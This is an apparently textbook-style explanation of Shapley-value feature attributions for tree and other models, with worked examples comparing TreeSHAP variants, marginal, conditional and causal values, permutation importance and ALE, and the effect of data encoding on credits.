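In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed two decision trees that compute the same function of two features, each between −1 and 1. The output depends only on whether each feature is above or below 0.

| Region | x1 | x2 | Output | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | below 0 | below 0 | 2.03 | 33% |
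| Bottom right | above 0 | below 0 | 2.03 | 1% |
| Top left (R2 in the paper) | below 0 | above 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Top right | above 0 | above 0 | 2 | 39% |

The first tree tests x2. If x2 is below 0, the tree returns 2.03; otherwise it tests x1 and returns 1 or 2. The second tree tests x1 first and then x2 on both branches, so it has four leaves, two of which return 2.03.

Training could produce either tree. Software that grows trees usually starts with the question that leaves the least variance within the two resulting groups. The variance of the output is 0.203 before any question, 0.160 after the question about x2 and 0.158 after the question about x1. The last two values are so close that a slightly different training sample could change which question comes first.

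### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

The Shapley formula needs v(S), the model's average output when only the features in S keep their values. The *path-dependent* variant of TreeSHAP computes it by walking down the tree. When a question concerns a feature in S, the algorithm follows the branch that the case takes. When it concerns any other feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases at that question that went down it. The tree already stores the counts needed for these weights, so the method needs no other data.

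Take a case in the top left region. The prediction is 1 and the average output is 1.740, so the two credits must add up to −0.740. In the first tree:

- If only x1 is known, the question about x2 sends 34% of the weight to 2.03 and 66% to the top half, where x1 leads to 1. The average is 1.350.
- If only x2 is known, the walk goes straight to the top half, where 27 of every 66 training cases lie on the left. The average is (0.27·1 + 0.39·2)/0.66 = 1.591.

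The credit to x1 is therefore ½(1.350 − 1.740) + ½(1 − 1.591), or −0.49, and x2 gets the remaining −0.25. In the second tree:

- If only x1 is known, the walk goes to the left half, where 33 of every 60 training cases lie at the bottom. The average is (0.33·2.03 + 0.27·1)/0.60 = 1.567.
- If only x2 is known, 60% of the weight goes left to 1 and 40% goes right to 2. The average is 1.400.

Now x1 gets −0.29 and x2 gets −0.45. The trees, and the method's two sets of averages, compare with marginal and conditional Shapley values as follows. (The conditional row assumes that only the side of 0 matters to how the features vary together.)

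| Method | Average with only x1 known | Average with only x2 known | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, first tree | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, second tree | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

Each path-dependent row takes one average from the marginal row and one from the conditional row. A known feature at the top of the tree narrows the training data for every question below it, which gives a conditional average. If the known feature is lower down, the walk has already split over all the data before reaching it, which gives a marginal average. The order of the questions therefore decides which feature gets which average. More training data would not change this, since the counts would only move closer to the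 shares in the first table. If the features were independent, all four rows would be the same.

Filom and colleagues rank features by signed credit. Since −0.25 is greater than −0.49, they describe x2 as the top contributor in the first tree and x1 in the second. By magnitude, the top feature is x1 in the first tree and x2 in the second. Under either convention, the order reverses between the trees for the 27% of cases in this region. The trees agree on the ranking in the other three regions.

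Magnitude is the natural choice for a lender. Filom and colleagues point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. If a low output means rejection, the main factor is the feature with the most negative credit. A lender using the first tree would name x1 and a lender using the second would name x2, although both would make the same decision about every applicant.

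### Outputs alone, or structure too

A method that uses only a model's outputs cannot show how the model arrives at them, but one that uses the model's structure may show details that only reflect how someone happened to build it.

The argument for explaining a model by its outputs alone is that only the outputs affect an applicant. If two models would make the same decision for everyone, any difference in the reasons an applicant gets from them comes from the lender's software, not from the decision. In the example, the reason would depend on a near tie in training. Explanations that can change while the decisions stay the same are also hard to audit, because a company could rebuild its tree to get a more convenient reason.

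Some questions, however, are about how a tree computes its output. The first tree never looks up x1 when x2 is below 0, while the second tree always does. This matters if x1 is an expensive medical test, or if a rule forbids the model from consulting x1 in those cases. Queries can show that x1 doesn't affect the output in those cases, but not whether the model looks it up. Someone repairing or modifying a tree also needs to know its actual splits.

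Path-dependent TreeSHAP serves neither need well. Its credits depend on the order of the questions, but nobody could work out that order from −0.49 and −0.25, whereas a drawing of the tree would show it. The method is, however, fast and needs no reference data. Filom and colleagues also picked the example's numbers to produce a tie, so it is evidence only that the ranking can reverse, not that it often does. Two related methods for trees share the defect of depending on the order of the questions: an older one that credits only features on the case's own path, and a newer one that drops a tree's contribution on reaching a question about an absent feature.

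### Using structure to compute an answer that doesn't depend on it

As with counterfactuals, an algorithm can use a model's internals to calculate marginal Shapley values faster without changing what they mean. The *interventional* variant of TreeSHAP does this. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, supplied the first detailed proof that it works, and note that the software uses this variant by default whenever the user provides reference data. It compares the case with one reference case at a time and averages the results. For the case in the top left region, there are four kinds of comparison:

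| Reference case in | Share | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 33% | 0 | −1.03 |
| Bottom right | 1% | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| Top left | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 39% | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The algorithm does not try every combination of features for each comparison. It treats the tree as a sum of leaves, each of which contributes its value c if the input meets all the conditions on the path to it, and 0 otherwise. By linearity, it can explain the leaves separately and add the results. For one leaf, it sorts the features on the path:

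1. If the case and the reference case both meet a feature's conditions, the feature makes no difference, so the algorithm ignores it.
2. If neither meets them, no mixture of the two can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing.
3. Let k be the number of features whose conditions only the case meets, and r the number whose conditions only the reference case meets. A mixture reaches the leaf only if it takes all k from the case and all r from the reference case.
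4. Each of the k features gets +c·(k − 1)!·r!/(k + r)!, and each of the r features gets −c·k!·(r − 1)!/(k + r)!.

With a reference case in the bottom right, the first tree's leaf for 2.03 contributes −2.03 to x2. The leaf for 1 contributes +0.5 to each feature, and the leaf for 2 contributes +1 to x2 and −1 to x1. The totals are −0.50 for x1 and −0.53 for x2, as in the table. The second tree has two leaves for 2.03. They contribute +1.015 and −1.015 to x1, which cancel, and −1.015 each to x2, which add up to −2.03, so the totals are the same as for the first tree.

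A model with 40 features has about a trillion feature combinations, but only 64 matter for a tree that uses six. The path rule takes even less computation, but its running time grows with the number of leaves times the number of reference cases, so large reference sets are slow. The SHAP documentation recommended 100 to 1,000 reference cases when Filom and colleagues wrote their paper.

Later algorithms avoid much of this computation. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, compute both variants with a single algorithm that uses the frequency of each combination of passed and failed conditions along a path. For the interventional variant, it counts these combinations in the reference data, and for the path-dependent variant, it calculates their frequencies from the counts stored in the tree. *Woodelf++* (2026) attributes the reduction in computation to processing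 each data set once, whereas the naive approach compares every case with every reference case. With 100,000 cases and 1,000 reference cases, that is about 101,000 steps instead of 100 million. Another part of the computation triples with each extra level of the tree, so the method suits shallow trees.

#### A closed formula for symmetric trees

Sometimes the model already contains all the reference data that the calculation needs. A *symmetric* tree applies the same test at every node on a level. CatBoost, a library for models that add up many trees, grows such trees by default. The second tree in the example is symmetric, and its leaves store the share of training data in each of the four regions. These shares are enough to work out that x1 is below 0 in 60% of the data, a figure needed for the marginal values. The first tree stores only a combined 34% for the bottom half, so the 60% can't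 be calculated from it.

For a symmetric tree, Filom and colleagues prove a formula that replaces the reference cases with leaves. In the notation of the path rule, it is

φi = Σ c(A) · p(B) · wi(A,B)

where the sum runs over all pairs of leaves A and B, c(A) is the value at A, and p(B) is the share of data that ends at B. The weight wi(A,B) is the factor from step 4 for leaf A with a reference case from leaf B, including its sign, or zero if feature i gets no credit. For a tree that asks about d different features, once each, 2·3^(d−1) of the weights are not zero. That is 6 for the second tree and 486 for a tree with six levels.

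Every case at a leaf gets the same credits from that tree, so software can calculate those credits once and store them. In the table below, T is the number of symmetric trees, L is the largest number of leaves in a tree, and n is the number of reference cases. The entries show how the amount of computation grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Algorithm | Preparation per leaf | Work to explain one case | Variance of the error in marginal values |
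|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | none | T · L · (log L)² | Does not estimate them |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | none | T · L · n | Shrinks as 1/n |
| Closed formula with stored results | T · L^1.58 · log L | T · log L | Shrinks as 1/(size of the training set) |

For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and 200 reference cases, the interventional entry is 12.8 million and the stored-results entry is 6,000. The stored results are also more accurate because the leaf shares come from the whole training set.

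#### Models built from products

Other models allow similar shortcuts. Suppose an insurer starts from a premium of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 for the driver's age, 1.2 for the region and 2 for the car, which makes 3.6. Writing the factors as (1 + 0.5)(1 + 0.2)(1 + 1) and multiplying out gives a term for every group of features. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members, so the credit for age is

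0.5 + (0.5·0.2)/2 + (0.5·1)/2 + (0.5·0.2·1)/3 = 0.83

The region gets 0.38 and the car gets 1.38. With 50 features there would be too many groups to list.

*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid listing every group of features for one class of models. A *Gaussian process* predicts a value and a measure of its uncertainty. In this class, the prediction is a sum of terms for all groups of features, each built from products of one-feature functions. A recursion called Newton's identities gives the total for all pairs, then all triples, and so on, without forming each group separately. The computation grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each new one. The method also gives a variance for each credit, which can't be computed from a table of ordinary predictions.

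Their algorithm computes v(S) by adding up the model's own terms for the groups of features inside S. Each term must average zero over each of its features, so once the features' distributions are chosen, the terms depend only on the function the model computes, not on how the model is written. The results are Shapley values for a baseline in which every feature is drawn separately from its own distribution. They can differ from marginal values computed by drawing absent features together from real cases.

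Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, cover a wider range of products, including the leaves of a tree. They write the credit for age as

0.5 · ∫ (1 + 0.2t)(1 + t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

where t is the chance that each of the other features is switched on. The integrand is a polynomial, and a standard rule called Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates it exactly from its values at a few points. With d features, half of d, rounded up, is always enough, and far fewer points often suffice if the user accepts a small error. On a survival model with 396,065 features, exact values took 311 seconds per patient. With a guaranteed error of at most one millionth, apart from rounding, they took 0.36 seconds.

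### How hard exact Shapley values are

These shortcuts depend on the type of model, and for some types there is probably no shortcut that always works. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some power of its size (*polynomial time*). A fast method for any *NP-hard* problem would also give fast methods for thousands of well-known problems that have none so far. *#P-hard* problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to such problems, which most researchers think is harder than finding one solution.

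*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) sorts many combinations of model, baseline and type of Shapley value in this way. The summary below combines its results for marginal values with the others in this part.

| Model | Exact marginal Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, single trees, sums of trees | Polynomial time |
| Tree ensembles that return a majority vote | NP-hard |
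| Logistic regression that returns a probability | #P-hard |
| Neural networks with standard units | NP-hard or similar |
| Neural networks with weights of only −1 and +1 | NP-hard with one hidden layer, polynomial time if the width is fixed |

The second row may be surprising, since a vote among trees looks hardly more complicated than a sum. The proof uses a puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition like "A or B or not C". For a list of m clauses:

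1. For each clause, build a tree that votes yes if the clause holds and an extra feature, the switch, is on.
2. Add m − 1 trees that always vote no. The majority is then yes only if all m clauses hold and the switch is on.
3. Explain the input in which every feature is 1 against a baseline in which every feature is 0. Mixtures of the two run through every possible choice of true and false.

The switch's Shapley value is above zero exactly when some choice satisfies the whole list, so anyone who could calculate it quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly. If the model returned the average of the votes, an algorithm could avoid this difficulty by explaining each tree separately, because Shapley values are linear.

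For logistic regression, the difficulty of computing an exact explanation depends on the output scale. Log-odds are easy to explain. The odds are also easy, because they are a product, which QuadraSHAP handles quickly. Probabilities are #P-hard to explain exactly, even when the features are independent.

Conditional Shapley values are harder to compute than marginal ones. For a single tree, they take polynomial time if the features are independent, but computing them is NP-hard when the distribution is an actual data set. The designers of path-dependent TreeSHAP meant it to estimate conditional values, but because it runs in polynomial time, it could not have computed them exactly for every tree unless P = NP. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that other kinds of local explanation are also often intractable, even for decision trees and linear models, so a model that people can read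 may still take a lot of computation to explain.

The last row of the table comes from *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* by Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025). They translate a network with weights of −1 and +1 into a *tensor train*, a chain of small tables of numbers that are multiplied together to get the output. Computing Shapley values for such a chain takes polynomial time and is very fast on many processors working in parallel. The chain stays manageable for a narrow network of any depth but can become enormous for a wide one. They also translate trees, sums of trees and linear models into tensor trains, so the parallel speed-up applies to those as well.

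All these hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses this by calculating guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a feature's Shapley value. The algorithm groups the sets of other features and uses the network's weights to bound how much the feature could add to any set in a group. It multiplies these bounds by the group's total weight in the Shapley formula and adds up the results. If the total bounds are too far apart, it splits a group into the sets that contain some other feature and those that don't, then repeats the calculation.

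For the function x1 + x1·x2 from earlier, at (1,1), x1 adds 1 to the output without x2 and 2 with it, so a single group can only place the Shapley value of x1 between 1 and 2. Splitting on x2 gives two groups with weight one half each, and the bounds meet at 1.5. A linear model needs no splits, while a network with strong interactions may need exponentially many, but a user can stop once the bounds are narrow enough. In experiments on tables and images, the algorithm handled search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could. Researchers can also use its exact values to measure the error of sampling methods such as KernelSHAP on networks where this was previously impossible.

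## A model with correlated inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants by income alone, although its data also record their education. Income (x1) and education (x2) are each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Although the model, f = x1, is additive and has only one term, the marginal Shapley value of education is 0 and the conditional one is ρ·x2/2.

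### Two answers for an unused feature

The Shapley formula uses v(S), the average output when only the features in S keep their values. If only education keeps its value, marginal Shapley values average over the incomes of all applicants, and conditional Shapley values average over the incomes of applicants with the same education. For a normal distribution, the conditional average income is ρ·x2.

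| Features kept | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | x1 | x1 |
| Education | 0 | ρ·x2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives the credits:

- Marginal: φ2 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(x1 − x1) = 0, which leaves φ1 = x1.
- Conditional: φ2 = ½(ρ·x2 − 0) + ½(x1 − x1) = ρ·x2/2, which leaves φ1 = x1 − ρ·x2/2.

With ρ = 0.6, an applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both features gets marginal credits of 1 for income and 0 for education, and conditional credits of 0.7 and 0.3. Another applicant has exactly average income but education two standard deviations above average. The prediction equals the average prediction, so both marginal credits are 0. The conditional credits are −0.6 for income and +0.6 for education. They describe what an observer would learn rather than anything the model does, since the observer would expect a high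 income from the education, and the actual income is lower than that.

Conditional credits also depend on how many unused columns the data contain. If the lender's table has a second copy of the education column, each copy gets ρ·x2/3. The first applicant's education then gets 0.4 in total instead of 0.3, though the model and the applicant are the same. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the general problem that somebody has to decide which columns to include before calculating the credits, and this decision changes the results.

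### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. KernelSHAP then used marginal averages as an approximation, which is exact if the features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place. They distinguish observing a value from setting it. An applicant's education is evidence about their income, but overwriting the education field in the lender's software doesn't change the income field. An explanation of the software should therefore set some inputs and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which gives the marginal average. This doesn't require knowing how education affects income in the world.

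Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also raise a practical objection. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, and the conditional values gave credit to the other seven. Worse, continuous measurements may each occur only once in a data set, so that the only row matching the case is the case itself. The first feature in any order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same credit, whatever the model is. Averaging over similar rows avoids this, but the credits then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

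They also report that conditional values fail linearity, which would mean failing the sum test. In their example, nearly all cases have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, and the case to explain is a rare one with x = 5 and y = 5. The feature y gets a credit of 22.5 in the model y² and none in the model x, but 13.25 in the model y² + x. The totals differ because they explain each part using only the feature it contains. If both features are included in every explanation, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. Conditional values pass the sum test if the data and the list of features stay fixed.

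Marginal values have a different weakness, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a "catch-22". If a data set contains x1, x2 and their product as a third feature, replacing the third feature alone creates inputs in which it no longer equals the product. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, but its outputs on them still affect the explanation. Marginal values can also differ between models that make the same predictions for every applicant. If income and education were perfectly correlated, a model that used only education would match the lender's predictions, but marginal values would give all the credit to education instead of income. Conditional values would split the credit equally between the two features for both models.

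In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Their first experiment used a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value, set them to their averages one at a time, and recorded how far the log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost inevitable, and it illustrates the definition of marginal Shapley values more than it tests it, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value.

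Their second experiment, on scientific discovery, used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They predicted the response with a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they assigned credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. But marginal values did about as well on an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

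Conditional values can also reveal that a model's predictions vary with a sensitive feature that its builders left out. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a mortality model didn't use body mass index, but the index still got credit because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist size. They note that an ordinary check of correlations can also find features that stand in for a sensitive one.

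Marginal values are better for judging whether an explanation fits a model's structure, because they are nonzero only for features that the function depends on. Conditional values measure how much a feature reveals about the prediction, which depends on both the model and the population.

### Causal Shapley values

Neither kind of value takes into account why education and income vary together. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) defines v(S) as the average prediction if someone set the features in S in the real world, not just in the software, and let any effects on the other features follow. If education raises income, setting education to x2 moves the average income to ρ·x2. If income affects education instead, or if parental wealth affects both, setting education does not change income.

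A related proposal, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), keeps conditional averages but counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a linear model with one unused feature. With the features named as in the lender's model, the credit to education is:

| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal |
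|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education affects income | 0 | ρ·x2/2 | ρ·x2 | ρ·x2/2 |
| Income affects education | 0 | ρ·x2/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Something else affects both | 0 | ρ·x2/2 | ρ·x2/2 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | ρ·x2/2 | ρ·x2/2 | ρ·x2/2 |

Restricting the orders makes the credits sensitive to the causal assumptions. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. When the output is 1, averaging over both orders gives each switch a credit of 0.25. If the analyst declares that one switch comes before the other, the asymmetric credits are 0 for the first switch and 0.5 for the second, even if the assumed effect of the first on the second has zero strength.

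Heskes and colleagues also explained a boosted-tree model of bike rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values were nearly the same on both days, and temperature received most of the credit. In the causal values, season received credit as well, and the values differed between the days because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal values are useful to someone planning bike supply, but less useful to an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model depends on.

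The method requires a causal model of the features, which the data alone can't supply, since all four rows of the table are compatible with the same correlation. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by using the fact that setting a variable makes no difference if other set variables block all its routes to the outcome. Many sets of features therefore share one value of v. For 20 variables in a single causal chain, this cuts the number of averages from roughly a million to about 20, but for some causal graphs it doesn't cut the number at all. The paper also proves that, assuming the causal graph is correct, data that can determine the effect of setting each variable by itself can also determine every average the method needs.

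### Importance scores and effect curves

Unrealistic inputs are also a problem for methods that describe a feature over a whole data set. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's column without regard to the others and reports the rise in the model's error, usually averaged over several shuffles.

Partial dependence averages single-row curves called *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves. Each curve holds the other features fixed at the row's values, so despite the name, it does not condition on features as conditional Shapley values do.

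Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced *accumulated local effects* (ALE) as an alternative to partial dependence:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for instance, uses 20 with equal shares of the data.
2. For each row, query the model with the feature at the upper edge of the row's interval and again at the lower edge. Keep the row's other values.
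3. Average the differences between the two outputs within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right to get a curve.
5. Shift the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

With 1,000 rows and 20 grid values, partial dependence takes 20,000 queries. ALE takes 2,000, however many intervals there are.

A data set of four rows shows how the methods differ. The rows are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), and the outcome equals x1. The model f = x1 predicts it perfectly. So does h = x1 + (x1 − x2)², because the squared term is zero on every row. Nothing in the data distinguishes f from h. The methods report the following about x2:

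| Method | Inputs queried | Result for f | Result for h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, x2 shuffled to 3, 1, 4, 2 | (1,3), (2,1), (3,4), (4,2) | 0 | 2.5 (average absolute error) |
| ICE curve for the row (1,1) | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 5, 10 |
| Partial dependence | All 16 combinations | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 6, 4, 4, 6 |
| ALE, interval edges at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 | Each row with x2 half a unit higher and lower | Flat at 0 | Flat at 0 |

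None of the shuffled rows occurs in the data, and 12 of the 16 combinations that partial dependence averages over don't occur either. The output of h reaches 13 at (4,1), while no real row has an output above 4. The U-shaped curve describes h correctly, but its shape comes entirely from cases that never occur.

ALE also queries combinations outside the data, but only slightly outside. Its curve depends on the choice of intervals, especially with so few rows. If the interval edges are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the curve for h before the final shift is 0, 0, −1, −2, because most rows sit at the top of their interval. More rows in each interval would average out the effect of their positions.

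ALE also avoids the problem that conditional Shapley values have with unused features. It averages changes in the model's output, and changing education (x2) never changes the lender's score, so the ALE curve for education is flat at any correlation. A simpler way to stay near the data is to average the outputs of all rows with a similar x2, but for the lender's model this gives education a curve with slope ρ, which is the effect of income.

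### How trained models behave where there are no data

The model h was invented to make a point. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, measured the problem in models trained in the usual way. (A 2021 version with Zhou as a third author has the title *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.) They simulated 2,000 rows with ten features between 0 and 1 and the outcome

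y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + a little noise

All features were independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. A random forest, a neural network and a linear model were trained on each of 50 simulated data sets, and the features were then ranked by permutation importance.

With no correlation, all three models gave the ranking that the coefficients imply. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x1 and x2 above x9 too, although x9 has a larger coefficient. The linear model kept the correct ranking because its formula also holds where there are no data.

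A smaller simulation, in which the outcome depended only on x1, shows why the forest fails. When x1 and x2 are strongly correlated, the data lie along a diagonal, and shuffling x2 creates many points in the empty corners. A leaf that covers an empty corner also covers training rows near one end of the diagonal, and it returns their average outcome. The prediction can therefore change a lot when x2 changes, even though x2 has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks have a different problem in the empty corners, where the predictions of 100 networks varied much more than they did near the data.

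More data only partly corrects the exaggerated importance of x1 and x2. Hooker and Mentch lowered both coefficients to 0.8, which should give the two inputs an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. Larger samples removed the exaggeration when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, they lowered the rank without bringing it below 5.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) used a linear regression with pair terms to predict house prices in real data from Boston. Its R² on test data was about 0.92. For one house, the model predicted a price of 6.0, compared with an average of 22.5, but SHAP gave the local tax rate an attribution of +448. The model had predicted prices near −1,000 for some of the altered inputs used to compute that attribution. A random forest on the same data was much less affected,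 probably because a forest can't return a value outside the range of its training outcomes.

The size of the error thus depends on both the model and the correlation, and it can't be determined from an explanation alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs also makes explanations unreliable as audit evidence.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to shuffle conditionally, replacing a feature only with values that plausibly occur alongside the row's other values. Another is to remove the feature, train a new model without it, and see how much the error rises. For the lender's model with ρ = 0.6, squared error and an outcome equal to income, the importance scores are:

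| Method | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional shuffle | 2(1 − ρ²) = 1.28 | 0 |
| Removing the feature and refitting | 1 − ρ² = 0.64 | 0 |

Unlike conditional Shapley values, these remedies give no importance to education. But income's score falls toward 0 as the correlation ρ rises toward 1, although income is the only feature the model uses. The remedies measure what a feature adds to the others, so two features that carry the same information can both appear useless. Hooker and Mentch suggest checking for this by removing such pairs together.

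In the simulation, the conditional shuffle and several forms of refitting gave nearly the same ranking for all three kinds of model. They ranked x1 and x2 lower than with independent inputs. The choice of importance score can matter in practice. In a random forest that predicted hourly bike rentals, temperature ranked high under the standard shuffling score but low after shuffling and retraining. Someone choosing features by the standard score might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

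Refitting requires training another model for every feature, which takes the training data and the training method, so an outsider who can only query the model can't do it. It also measures how well a new model could do without a feature, rather than how much the original model uses it. A conditional shuffle keeps the original model but requires a second model to describe how each feature depends on the others.

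Borgonovo and colleagues propose a version of the second model that takes relatively little computation. They convert each feature to a normal (bell-curve) scale by rank, predict it from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors, add them to the predictions, and convert the results back. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the converted features are jointly normal. They tested the method on Hooker and Mentch's simulation, where the correct conditional importance of x1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. This importance is twice a Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis. The estimates nearly matched the correct values for the linear model and the neural network, and varied more for the forest.

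In the Boston regression, this shuffle reduced the measured importance of one zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72. A related method, which replaces features with artificial copies called knockoffs, reduced it only to 54. The measured importance therefore depends heavily on how the user models the relations between features.

Importance scores can also be based on ALE. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) develops such a score because marginal and conditional scores often differ drastically when features are highly correlated. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two ALE-based scores. One gave a ranking far from the correct conditional ranking. The other rated x1 and x2 the same as x3, x4 and x5, as if there were no correlation, which is wrong by the conditional standard but agrees with the coefficients.

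### Estimating conditional Shapley values with foundation models

Computing conditional Shapley values requires an estimate of v(S) for every set of features S. These values can be estimated by regression, because the average output given the features in S is also the prediction from those features that minimizes mean squared error. A user can record the model's outputs on the training data and fit a separate regression for each S to predict them, which takes 16,382 regressions for 14 features.

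*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) replaces these regressions with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and makes predictions for new rows without further training, so the same network can handle every set of features.

They first tested it on simulated data with eight features, for which they could calculate the correct Shapley values. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assume normally distributed features did better at high correlations, but the simulated features were normal. Those methods became notably worse when the features followed a different distribution.

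On real data, they scored each method by the squared gap between the model's prediction and the estimate of v(S), averaged over the test cases and sets of features. Lower is better, and the true conditional averages would give the lowest expected score. TabPFN had the best score on three of five data sets. On measurements of abalone, a shellfish, it beat the previous best method by about 3% and took 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, although on different hardware. Marginal averages can be a poor approximation. On a version of the abalone data with only continuous features, whose average correlation was 0.89, they scored 8.68, compared with 1.14 for TabPFN.

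The models for the other two data sets had outputs that move in jumps. On census data, TabPFN came close to the best tree-based method and took three days instead of 35. On wine data, where the model was a random forest, TabPFN's best score was 0.129, while random forest regressions scored 0.071. Olsen and Christensen recommend estimating v(S) with a regression that resembles the model being explained, which requires knowing or guessing what kind of model it is. Their calculations also cover every set of features, so the work still doubles with each feature added.

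## The same person described by different columns

Whoever prepares a data set decides which columns describe a person. One lender may store age in years and another may store an age band. Housing can be a single column that contains "rents" or "owns", or two columns of ones and zeros. Using an age band discards information, but even a choice that discards none, such as splitting the housing column in two, can change a Shapley value.

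Suppose a lender approves applicants only if their income is high enough (A) and they pass an identity check (B1) and an address check (B2). The rule is f = A·B1·B2, the same three-way product as in the regrouping test, and all three columns switch from 0 to 1. As before, each column gets 1/3 of the credit, so the two checks together get 2/3. If the lender stores both checks in one column B, they get only 1/2.

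The column that switches last raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit for that order. The checks get their extra credit from the orders B1, A, B2 and B2, A, B1, where income (A) switches between them. A check comes last in both orders, and neither order is possible when B is a single column.

Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its members, and this determines the size of the discrepancy. If an interaction involves k columns of a group and m features outside it, adding up the columns' values gives the group k/(k + m) of the interaction, while treating the group as one feature gives it 1/(1 + m). These shares are equal if only one column of the group takes part or if no outside feature does. The two methods therefore agree in a model that is a sum of single-column terms. They can differ in trees and neural networks, which can easily contain interactions between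 several columns of a group and features outside it.

### One-hot encoding

Many models accept only numbers, so software often converts a category into *one-hot* columns. There is one column for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Housing becomes a "rents" column and an "owns" column. A model that flags high-income renters could then compute either of these:

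- A·rents
- A·rents·(1 − owns)

The two formulas agree on every real applicant. They differ only for someone marked as both renting and owning, but the Shapley calculation creates such a person whenever it switches "rents" before "owns". When a high-income renter is compared with a low-income owner, the first formula gives A and "rents" 1/2 each. The second gives all three columns 1/3, because it is A·B1·B2 again with B2 = 1 − owns. Housing therefore gets 1/2 or 2/3 in total, depending on the model's output for people who can't exist. If housing is a single column, it gets 1/2 either way.

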